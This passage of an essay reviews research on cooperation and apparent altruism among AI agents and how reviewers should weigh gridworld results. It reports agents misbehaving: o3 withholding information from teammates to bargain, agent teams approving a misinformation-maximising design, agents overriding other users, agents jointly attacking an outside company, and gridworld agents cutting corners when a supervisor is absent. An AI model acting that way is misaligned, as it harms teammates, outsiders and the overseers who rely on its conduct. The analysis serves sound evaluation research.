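A team can fail because its members won't help or because they aren't good at the work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating half of the exchange. In one condition, a program made every request for information, and the agents only had to reply and hand in finished tasks. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right information and hand in the tasks.

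| Tasks completed, compared with the simple program | Ordinary runs | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions, so it seems to have struggled with the task itself. o3 did almost perfectly when the program answered requests, but completed hardly anything when it had to answer them itself. In 39% of its notes to itself, o3 planned to withhold information or bargain with it. It wrote that one piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The game had no bargaining, and nobody could gain by withholding anything. When the researchers added a small bonus for each piece shared, o3's output nearly tripled.

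The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that fail to cooperate because it did badly when the program made the requests. But in ordinary runs it answered about 95% of requests truthfully. Perhaps it could not handle so many automatic requests, in which case this condition did not measure its willingness to help.

The agents lost nothing by helping, so even the best scores are evidence that a model follows its instructions when it has no incentive of its own to do so, not that it is altruistic. The failures are more informative. If a model withholds help from its own team when it would lose nothing by helping, there is little reason to expect it to make sacrifices for a stranger.

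In earlier tests, the models' lack of ability was the more obvious problem. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put agents running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into Melting Pot's version of Commons Harvest. The models had trouble reading a map made of symbols, so the researchers described each apple, tree and player in words and gave its coordinates. They also let the agents choose broad actions, such as going to a position, instead of single steps, and in some runs told them to be cooperative.

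To do well as a group, the agents had to leave the last apple on each tree and stop trained bots from stripping the orchard. They were inclined to cooperate but did not seem to understand how to do it effectively. In a study by Guo and colleagues two years later, the agents stripped their orchard bare even though some had worked out most of the hidden payoffs.

### Long memories and old grudges

Most games with language models last ten rounds or fewer, but an agent that handles a company's orders might deal with the same supplier hundreds of times. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each game ran for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

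When they could see no earlier rounds, six of the seven models rarely cooperated in the public goods game. Seeing one or two rounds usually increased cooperation a great deal, because a player could then return a favour. As the record grew longer, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

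Liu and colleagues showed that the length of the text was not the main cause by keeping the record at 80 rounds but replacing the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. A player that could see 80 rounds kept encountering a partner's defection after it would have disappeared from a two-round record. When players with different memory lengths were paired, the one with the longer memory cooperated less.

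Some of this is ordinary reciprocity. A player that sees a long record of cooperation has good reason to trust its partner, even if the record is false. A company should worry, however, that one early defection can start a cycle of retaliation that neither side ends, although both would earn more by ending it.

Liu and colleagues also tested each model with and without written reasoning, which gives clearer evidence about the effect of reasoning than comparing different models does. Reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in one game when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason first. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model always cooperated with 80 rounds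 of history, even when it reasoned first.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on long-term reasoning in the public goods game, and it then cooperated more in the other three games too. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as much as to think ahead.

Results for Llama 3.3 70B varied widely from study to study. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found it the most generous of the models they tested, and Liu and colleagues saw it cooperate in every round of some games. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and, strangely, 22% of the time after its partner had defected.

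### What people do outside the laboratory

Economists have used these games on people for decades and have had the same trouble. The games give experimenters close control, but they are so artificial that behaviour in them may not match behaviour in ordinary life (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025).

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same people play several games, observed them in real social situations, and asked them about their past behaviour. The games did "a poor job" of explaining either the observed or the reported behaviour. They also combined the results of earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in the laboratory and in the field. Only about 40% of the correlations in those studies were statistically significant.

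A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in play account for about 2% of the differences in behaviour outside the game. Under standard statistical assumptions, an experimenter who predicted that the more generous of two players would also be the more generous in daily life would be right about 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Games might predict more about language models than about people, partly because researchers can measure how a model plays much more precisely. They can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, but they can usually observe each person only a few times, on days when that person may be tired or in a hurry.

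Precision does not help much, however, if the behaviour changes with the setting. Claude's restraint in Guo and colleagues' orchard disappeared when it had different partners, and GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed when it could see more of the past. A company makes similar changes whenever it gives a model a longer memory or other agents to work with. If it wants to know how a model will handle refunds, it should test the model on refunds, including some that customers don't know they are owed.

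## Can agents help one another and still act wrongly?

A company's agents could share everything they know and divide the work fairly, yet still withhold a refund owed to a customer, who takes no part in their teamwork. The company would miss this if it measured only how well the agents worked together.

### Two partners and somebody else's food

A prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can include a third agent, C, which owns a store of food and makes no moves. A and B can each cooperate by bringing the other a load from C's store, or defect by looking after themselves. C loses 4 points for each load taken.

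| | A | B | C | A and B together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 | −8 | 6 | −2 |
| **Only A cooperates** | 0 | 5 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| **Neither cooperates** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An experimenter who records only A's and B's points will report that cooperation tripled their total, without showing how it affected C. Two companies that fix prices are in much the same position as A and B, and their customers are in C's position.

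Training A to care about B makes things worse for C. Suppose A counts B's points as fully as its own. Whatever B does, B gains more points from A's cooperation than A loses, so A raids the store. If A were selfish, it would leave the store alone. If A also counts C's points fully, C's loss of 4 points outweighs A and B's joint gain of at most 3, so the raids stop.

But suppose C loses only half a point for each load taken. Two loads then leave the three agents with 5 points in total, compared with 2 if nobody touches the store. If A gives everyone's points equal weight, it will take the food, even though the food belongs to C and C never agreed. The numbers in the table would be the same even if A had promised to guard the store. A strict utilitarian might accept the raid if it did no further damage later, but most people would call it stealing.

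Most gridworlds leave out outsiders, property and honesty. Yoshida and Man's possessor and partner are alone in their world. Clean Up and Commons Harvest have more agents, but all of them are players, and no apple belongs to anyone until somebody eats it. Guo and colleagues' agents can't send messages, so they can't make promises or lie, and they never have to choose between being kind to a struggling partner and being honest with it. Bussmann and colleagues' cat comes closest to being an outsider, but it is the only other creature in the grid, and the designers wrote the imaginary swap with it in mind.

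Some newer tests of language models do include outsiders whom the agents could harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether agents in a game will accept a loss to avoid killing animals. Some models ran animals over even when they would have lost nothing by sparing them, and models that did more thinking were no more likely to spare them.

### How models treat other models

Large models increasingly work with one another, with one model handing out tasks to others, checking their code or running experiments on them. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) asked whether models show consideration for one another when they do this. They define welfare regard as a tendency to consider whether one's actions will be good or bad for another, for the other's own sake and not because the other is useful. This is altruism in the stronger sense, directed at something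 that may not have a welfare at all. Because behaviour can't establish the motive, they say they measure *apparent* welfare regard, meaning behaviour consistent with it.

They tested five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, including these:

- **Manager.** A reviewer insults a subagent, an agent working under the model being tested. Does the model comfort it?
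- **Coworker.** The model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and another agent can't run anything. Does the model give up places?
- **Peer.** On a forum, an agent with a different operator is struggling with a mathematical proof. Does the model comfort it or offer to help?
- **Researcher.** A user asks for an experiment that might distress or deceive another model. Does the model object or build in protections?
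- **Monitor.** The model reviews a conversation in which one agent abuses another. Does it step in?

The other two settings also tested sharing resources with a coworker. Overall, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models between 27% and 32%. The rates for three of the settings differ considerably from these averages.

| | Comforts insulted subagent | Comforts or praises struggling peer | Offers peer help | Steps in against abuse |
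|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 69% | 15% | 3% | 68% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 16% | 5% | 3% | 24% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 45% | 22% | 29% | 62% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 1% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| **Kimi K3** | 34% | 30% | 12% | 56% |

Grok looks callous in the first three columns and more protective than any other model in the last. But its zeros on the forum don't mean much, because it got stuck in a loop of posting "idle" and hardly engaged with anyone.

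A manager that comforts its subagent may not be concerned for it. In 91% of the episodes where a manager comforted its subagent, it also told the subagent to ignore the insults, which keeps the work moving. Gemini assured one subagent that its work was "literally saving our release". The judges recorded whether a message gave comfort, so false flattery could count as much as honest reassurance.

A model's generosity can also burden someone else. A model that gives up its places in the queue delays the work its own user asked for. Perhaps the user would have agreed, but the scoring counts the gift as regard for the coworker whether or not they would have.

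### Favouring one's own family

Two of the models, Claude and Gemini, treated models from their own family better than others. Claude showed regard for other Claude models 48% of the time and for other companies' models 36% of the time. Gemini offered help to a struggling Gemini peer in 60% of sessions and to other peers in 21%. Grok treated Grok models worse than others.

In one of the resource-sharing settings, Cassel and colleagues varied the recipient's model and its label separately, and found that Claude responded to the label. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Changing the model while keeping the label fixed made no significant difference.

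The size of this bias is less certain than its existence in that setting. Claude showed almost no bias as a manager or a peer. It showed an apparent gap of 22 percentage points as a monitor, but this shrank to about 3 when the researchers reran the test with more episodes. Gemini's 60% comes from only 20 sessions.

When agents act for people, an agent that favours some agents over others also treats people unfairly. Cassel and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent negotiates with customers' agents. If the lender's agent offers less credit to GPT agents than to Claude agents, some customers get less credit because of the assistant they happen to use.

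### The price of stepping in

To measure the effect of cost, the researchers told Claude, as a monitor, how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in.

| Conversations left unreviewed | Claude stepped in |
|---|---|
| **0** | 100% |
| **1** | 100% |
| **3** | 92% |
| **10** | 68% |
| **30** | 48% |
| **60** | 35% |
| **100** | 28% |
| **200** | 18% |

These figures cover three of the six conversations tested. In the other three, Claude stepped in at least 80% of the time at every price.

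Claude steps in less often when doing so leaves more conversations unreviewed, but this need not mean that it cares less, since those conversations may include abuse too. If more than one in thirty of them is as bad as the conversation in front of Claude, stepping in and leaving 30 unreviewed probably leaves more abuse unchecked than it stops. Claude didn't know that share, so it is hard to fault a monitor for being divided over whether to step in at that point. Cassel and colleagues also consider the decline reasonable.

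Expressed distress had a much more abrupt effect. In a version of the forum setting, Claude needed all of its remaining 12 minutes or so for its own task, and could reply to the struggling agent or keep working. When the agent's message expressed no more than moderate frustration, Claude replied in 3 of 450 decisions. When the agent wrote that it was getting "pretty frustrated" and starting to doubt itself, Claude replied in 142 of 150. When the agent was exhausted and demoralised, Claude replied in all 150.

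Responding to distress is considerate, but the agent that sent the moderate message needed help too. It described its trouble more calmly, writing in part, "Been at it a long while and it's just not clicking." A helper with such a sharp threshold for responding gives other agents a reason to sound desperate.

As an experimenter, Claude also voiced more concern for larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern. When asked to build an experiment that would falsely promise a small model a donation to charity, it reasoned that lying to a model of that size "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". This makes sense if a lie is wrong only because of its effect on the listener, but anyone who thinks that promises bind the speaker would object.

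### Good colleagues, bad advice

Agents can also be generous to one another while doing wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes agents that shared freely and gave up their own runs for the group while together attacking an outside company. Cassel and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say whether the agents acted out of concern for one another's welfare. The agents may have treated the whole group as a larger self, in which case their sacrifices were not altruism.

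A team of agents can do harm without intending to. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study at Anthropic, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of the same model. They based ten consulting tasks on cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies. In one task, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profits. Countrywide Financial had paid to settle allegations that it pursued those goals through discriminatory lending. In each team, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal. A language model then scored the proposal once for business value and once for ethics, using standards adapted from Claude's constitution.

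Two further tasks involved writing software. One team had to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. For these tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted the false articles recommended and the sepsis cases missed.

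Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports that in the lending task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Scores like the single agent's usually mean that it refused the job or proposed something else entirely. Refusals explain only part of the difference. Across the consulting tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a 1-to-7 scale, and still 2.27 after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal.

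Human raters found the same gap. They judged 74 proposals by the consequences of carrying them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. The raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered its ethics. In a team, an agent that was asked only for financial projections supplied them and left the rest to others. Some agents objected by email, but teammates busy with their own tasks ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a test that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the test without comment. Both agents would probably have counted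 as cooperative in a game.

The gap varied by model. The table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consulting** | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **News recommendation** | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three kinds of task. In the third, single agents and teams both behaved better, but the gap between them stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no overall gap because its ethics scores were low even when it worked alone. So teams don't always behave worse than their members, but one can't infer a team's conduct from tests of a single agent. The researchers designed these tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict, so the results are a poor estimate of how often ordinary teams act wrongly.

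The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent and had the agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four of their environments, the group did worse than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests. An agent can wrong other people by being too devoted to its own user.

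### Against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that this fault is built into empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he uses the word for feeling what one believes another person feels, which is close to affective empathy. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person, more readily someone nearby or similar to us, and leaves out everyone else. It does not grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. It can also make us cruel to whoever has hurt the person we feel for.

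Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which volunteers who were asked to imagine a sick girl's feelings were much more likely to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Instead of empathy, he recommends "rational compassion", by which he means caring about people without necessarily sharing their feelings, and working out how to do the most good.

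Bloom's criticism only partly applies to artificial agents. A designer could add a thousand more partners to Yoshida and Man's formula and the program would count every one correctly, so bad arithmetic need not be a problem. Partiality is still a problem, because the designer decides whom the formula includes. Claude's behaviour in Cassel and colleagues' tests fits Bloom's description in some respects. It favoured its own family and responded to whoever sounded most upset, but as a monitor it considered conversations it would never see.

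A common reply to Bloom is that acting well requires concern for others, even if concern isn't enough. Bloom can accept most of this, because compassion is a form of concern, but he denies that we need to share other people's feelings. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the possessor rarely shared food when its partner's hunger did not affect its own reward, which gives the reply some support as far as helping is concerned.

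Tennant and colleagues' deontological models learned not to betray a cooperative partner from a reward that ignored the partner's points, which is evidence against the claim that concern for others is always necessary. But the models also kept to this rule where it left both players worse off. An agent whose objective included its partner's welfare would have had a reason to make an exception, and it would also have some guidance in situations that no rule covered.

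An agent that cares equally about all three agents can still act wrongly. It will raid C's store when doing so lowers C's score by only half a point. To leave the store alone, it also has to give weight to whose food it is.

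## How should a reviewer weigh a gridworld result?

An agent that fed its partner from C's store would look generous in a paper that counted only the partner's meals. A reviewer has to decide how much that paper's result should raise their confidence that the same training would make a large model behave morally. The more likely the agent was to share food even if the training wouldn't have that effect in a large model, the less the result should raise it.

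### Counting a thousand methods

Suppose researchers have 1,000 methods for training agents to help one another, and 100 of them would produce moral behaviour in a large model. A method picked at random then has a 10% chance of being one of the 100. All the numbers in this example are invented to show the calculation, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose researchers try 1,000 methods in an easy gridworld test, and 100 of them would work in a large model. Of those 100, 95 succeed in the test. Of the other 900, 720 also succeed, because getting agents to share in a small grid takes little more than rewarding them for it. Only 95 of the 815 successful methods would work in a large model, so a success should raise a reviewer's estimate that a method would work there only slightly, from 10% to about 12%.

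A failure is more informative. The test fails 5 of the 100 good methods and 180 of the other 900, so about 3% of the methods that fail are good.

The likelihood ratio expresses this in one number. It is how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the method would produce moral behaviour in a large model, and the ratio for a success is 95/80, or about 1.19. To update a probability, one converts it to odds and multiplies:

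odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.19 gives 1.19 to 9, which is 12% again.

The table adds a harder test, perhaps one with unfamiliar partners and an outsider whom the agent could rob.

| Result | Chance if the method would work in a large model | Chance if it wouldn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
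| **Easy test: success** | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 12% |
| **Easy test: failure** | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 3% |
| **Harder test: success** | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 28% |
| **Harder test: failure** | 30% | 80% | 0.38 | 4% |

More of the methods that would work in a large model fail the harder test, but passing it is much stronger evidence that a method would work, because so few of the other methods pass. Even so, most methods that pass would not work in a large model.

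Reviewers may disagree about the 10% starting estimate. One who started at 50% would end at 54% after a success in the easy test and 78% after a success in the harder one. They can still agree on the likelihood ratio, so it makes sense for a review to focus on that.

It is hardest to estimate how often a method that wouldn't work in a large model would still succeed in the grid. In Yoshida and Man's simplest experiment, the weight on the partner's hunger was about five times the minimum needed to make sharing worthwhile. Any competent training procedure would have produced sharing, whether or not the same idea works in a language model. The likelihood ratio for that success is therefore close to 1.

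Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reaches a similar position using the idea of a severe test, from the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. He argues that a safety claim earns support by surviving real attempts to refute it. Successes that would have occurred even if the claim were false do not support it.

### Trying until it works

The 28% figure assumes the researchers ran the harder test once. Suppose instead they tried several settings, such as different learning rates or weights on the partner's reward, and reported a success if any worked. If each attempt is independent, the probabilities change as follows.

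| Settings tried | Chance of at least one success if the method would work in a large model | Chance if it wouldn't | Probability after a reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| **5** | 99.8% | 67% | 14% |
| **10** | Almost 100% | 89% | 11% |
| **20** | Almost 100% | 99% | 10% |

After 20 attempts, a success was almost certain either way and the reviewer is back at the starting point. (Real settings resemble one another, so their results tend to rise and fall together and the decline would be slower.)

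Suppose a team tried five settings and one worked. A reader who hears only about the success, and assumes it was the only attempt, will put the probability at 28%. Learning that the team tried five settings and at least one worked lowers it to 14%. Learning that the other four failed lowers it to less than 1%, because a method with a 70% chance of success in each setting would rarely fail in four out of five.

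Unpublished failures have the same effect when ten teams try the same method and only the successful ones write it up. If every team tries a different method, each published success is as strong evidence as before, but readers don't see how often such methods fail. Out of 100 methods like those in the example, 25 would pass the harder test. Someone who read only about those 25 would probably start with too high an estimate of the next method's chance of passing.

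Selective publication is a plausible worry in AI safety research. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception. They think their selection probably contains too many striking positive findings, since null results attract less attention. Those findings were alarming, but touching results, such as apparent altruism, also attract attention.

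Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment in a pilot for a larger survey. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but only one met his standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. These results can give only a rough picture because the sample was small and one person coded it.

### Failure in a simple world

Leike and colleagues treat misbehaviour in a simple grid as a warning about the real world, but they add that passing a set of tests can't prove there is no problem. The invented numbers for the easy test are consistent with this, since failure cut the probability that the method is good enough for a large model from 10% to 3%, and success hardly raised it. But that result depends on the assumption that a good enough method would fail in the grid only 5% of the time, and small agents also fail because they are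 small or have had very limited training.

Their own experiments contain failures with quite different causes.

| World | What the agents did | Cause | Would a large model do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lava:** the bridge over a lava lake moves by one square after training | Ran into the lava, or kept bumping into the same wall | They had trained on a single map and never had to learn what lava does | Perhaps not, since it has read about lava |
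| **Whisky:** drinking it earns 5 points but makes most later moves random | Drank it under one learning rule and avoided it under another | The first rule values the route to the goal as if a drunk agent could still follow it | Only if its training has a similar flaw |
| **Supervisor:** a shortcut costs 30 points, but only while a supervisor is present | Took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent | The reward made this the best choice | Quite possibly, and a more capable agent might discover it sooner |

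The lava result would be a poor reason to reject an algorithm for use in a large model, but the supervisor result is a real warning. Leike and colleagues draw a related distinction. An agent that keeps falling into lava loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct the fault.

A failure can also be uninformative because the method relies on abilities that a small agent lacks. Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour by training it on ethical reasons, but an agent whose whole policy is a table of 600 rows can't read them. Suppose such a method would fail in a gridworld 50% of the time if it works in large models and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A failure then lowers the probability that the method works in large models from 10% to about 8%, instead of to 3%.

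Poor tuning is another possible cause. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of different sizes with randomly chosen settings. For the smallest model, with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings gave a result close to the best found, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. A researcher who tried four random settings would therefore have about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

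Lourie and colleagues tried to estimate scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. They could not do this reliably with four or even 16 settings per size. With 64, the relationship was visible but imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate. They measured how well models predict text, so their numbers may not hold for agents that share food. However, Leike and colleagues found that standard algorithms needed a good deal of tuning to collect reward in their gridworlds.

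A reviewer can ask for evidence that the agent was able to succeed before treating its failure as a warning. For instance, the researchers could check that it learns to fetch food for itself, and to deliver food when it gets 60 points for each delivery. If it can do both but still lets its partner starve under the new method, the method is probably at fault.

More tuning makes an agent's failure stronger evidence and its success weaker evidence. Researchers can make a success more informative by tuning on some grids and testing on others, and by trying as many settings for the comparison agent as for their own.

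### What a checkerboard can establish

Philosophers of science call very simple, unrealistic models toy models, and one of their favourite examples is a gridworld. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling scattered two types of individual over a checkerboard. An individual stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to an empty square where that is true. Individuals will stay in mixed areas unless they are badly outnumbered, but after fairly few moves the board divides into separate clusters.

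Sjölin Wirling's *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* discusses an account on which the checkerboard model shows that segregation can arise even if people would be happy to live in mixed areas. This contradicts the idea that segregation must come from racist preferences, since a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is always or necessarily so. The checkerboard is too unlike a real city, however, to show why any particular city is segregated.

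Gridworld experiments can provide counterexamples to general claims. Perolat and colleagues' agent, which guarded its own patch of apples, is evidence against the claim that agents rewarded only for their own gains must exhaust a shared resource. One working example is enough to refute the claim that an agent needs to be told another agent's goals to help it.

Sjölin Wirling doubts that toy models establish as much as their admirers think. On a common view, a toy model is evidence that something is possible if the world it describes is credible in the way a realistic novel's is. She objects that a coherent story can still describe something impossible, as when the police in Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Readers need background knowledge to tell which coherent stories could be true, and she argues that nobody has worked out what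 knowledge is needed to judge toy models in the same way.

She also asks what kind of possibility is at issue. Faster-than-light travel could involve no contradiction and still be forbidden by the laws of physics. A gridworld agent that shares its food shows that a program can do this. The result leaves open the narrower question of whether a large language model, trained in ways that companies can afford and dealing with real people, could acquire moral behaviour by the same method.

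The best argument for small experiments is that they can isolate causes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares simplified AI systems to the mice on which medical researchers test treatments before giving them to people. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares simple, solvable cases of machine learning to models in physics, including the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Physicists have learned a great deal from the Ising model, even though no real magnet is that simple.

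Gridworlds make it easier to isolate a cause. Perolat and colleagues could remove the beam from their orchard, change nothing else, and see the agents run out of apples. When a team of Claude agents leaves apples on the trees, the cause might be its character training, something it read, the wording of the instructions or its notes from earlier trials. Separating these causes would mean retraining the model, which is very expensive.

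*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in using small models. A controlled experiment on a small model can identify a real cause, because the researchers change one thing and compare the results. But only experiments at a larger scale can establish that the cause has the same effect in a large model, however many small experiments are run. Some behaviour also appears only above a certain model size, so it can't be studied in smaller models.

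Developers can sometimes predict a large model's performance from smaller models. König and colleagues cite developers who did this accurately for a model with 67 billion parameters, using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions succeed most often for how well a model predicts text. Their record for scores on particular tasks is mixed, and nobody has a comparable scaling law for kindness.

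### What did the designers supply?

Reviewers of gridworld papers have no official checklist. In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Six months later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union) published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its advice is mostly about testing what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, which include tests of moral behaviour, but much of it applies to those too.

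The International Network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing and then define precisely what they want to measure, because the definition limits what they can later claim. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. A paper on altruistic agents should specify whether "altruistic" refers to the benefit to the partner, what the helper gives up or the helper's motive.

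Authors should also list what they supplied and what the agent learned. They may have written the reward, identified the partner, provided its energy level and chosen the weight. If so, the agent may have learned only a route across the grid. Without such a list, readers can easily credit the agent with something the authors supplied.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises a study in which researchers instructed models to give wrong answers and then reported that the models did so. The models may simply have been following instructions. The same objection applies to a gridworld agent that shares food after its designers have rewarded it for sharing, because trained agents tend to do what earns reward.

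Suppose a team adds an "empathy module" to its agent, changes the reward so that the partner's meals count, and compares the result with an ordinary selfish agent. Two things differ between these agents, and the reward alone may explain the sharing. To find the module's own effect, the team needs a second agent with the same reward and no module. In König and colleagues' terms, the effect is

average result with the module − average result without it

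with everything else held fixed. If 90% of agents with the module share and 85% of the others do, the module accounts for 5 percentage points at most. Other comparisons rule out other explanations:

| Comparison agent | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| **Moves at random** | How often sharing happens by accident |
| **Has the same reward but no module** | Whether the reward alone produces the sharing |
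| **Has the module, but receives a scrambled signal about its partner** | Whether a bigger network or an extra input explains the improvement |
| **Has the same reward, but its partner is never hungry** | Whether the agent responds to need or gives out of habit |

Summerfield and colleagues describe what happened when researchers neglected such comparisons. In the 1970s, several teams believed they had taught sign language to apes, but they had written down the most impressive signs without working out how many might have occurred by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove the same thing with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every session on video. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and when Terrace went through the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

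### Tests that a self-interested agent would fail

Tests raise the likelihood ratio most when an agent that had learned only to collect reward from a familiar partner would probably fail them.

A reviewer should first check whether the agent was tested with partners it did not train with, since it may depend on habits it shares with its training partner. These new partners should vary in their needs and behaviour, and some should be unable to return a favour.

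To test whether an agent will help without being rewarded, researchers need to give it a chance to help in a way it was never rewarded for. If it learned to feed hungry partners, they might shut a partner behind a door and see whether the agent opens it. They could also resume training without the reward for sharing and measure how long the sharing lasts. Switching off the reward without further training isn't a test, because the trained policy doesn't take the reward as an input and will act as before. With a language model, the experimenter can simply tell the model that helping won't affect the score, or check whether it still helps in the last round of a repeated game.

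Researchers should then raise, in steps, the number of points an agent loses by helping. An agent that counts its partner's welfare at half the value of its own should give up as many as 5 points, but no more, to bring the partner 10. If it still helps when it loses 50, it may care a great deal about its partner, or its choices may not take the loss into account. The researchers can find out which by adding an action that loses the agent the same 50 points but helps nobody. If the agent takes that action too, it isn't making a sacrifice for its partner when it helps.

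Finally, the experiment should include somebody outside the group whom the agent could harm, and the paper should report what happens to that outsider as prominently as it reports the partner's meals. Otherwise nobody would notice if the training objective omitted outsiders.

Passing several of these tests is stronger evidence than passing one. If a method passed three tests like the invented harder test, and the results were independent, its probability would rise from 10% to 28%, then 58%, then 83%. Three successes in nearly identical grids would add much less, because an agent that passes the first will probably pass the others for the same reason. Tests with strangers, locked doors and outsiders are therefore more useful than repeating the original test with the walls rearranged.

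### Every run, at several sizes

Training involves chance, so identical agents can turn out differently. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times per world and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because one algorithm was unstable. They disclosed this, and their main finding was that agents behaved badly even when they collected plenty of reward. The same deletion would be more serious in a paper that claimed success. If an agent shared food in 15 runs and let its partner starve in five, leaving out those five would raise the success rate from 75% to 100%.

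A paper should report all its runs, with some measure of how much their results vary. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The paper should also list every setting the researchers tried and what happened in each, since success in one setting is much weaker evidence if they tried 20 than if they tried only that one.

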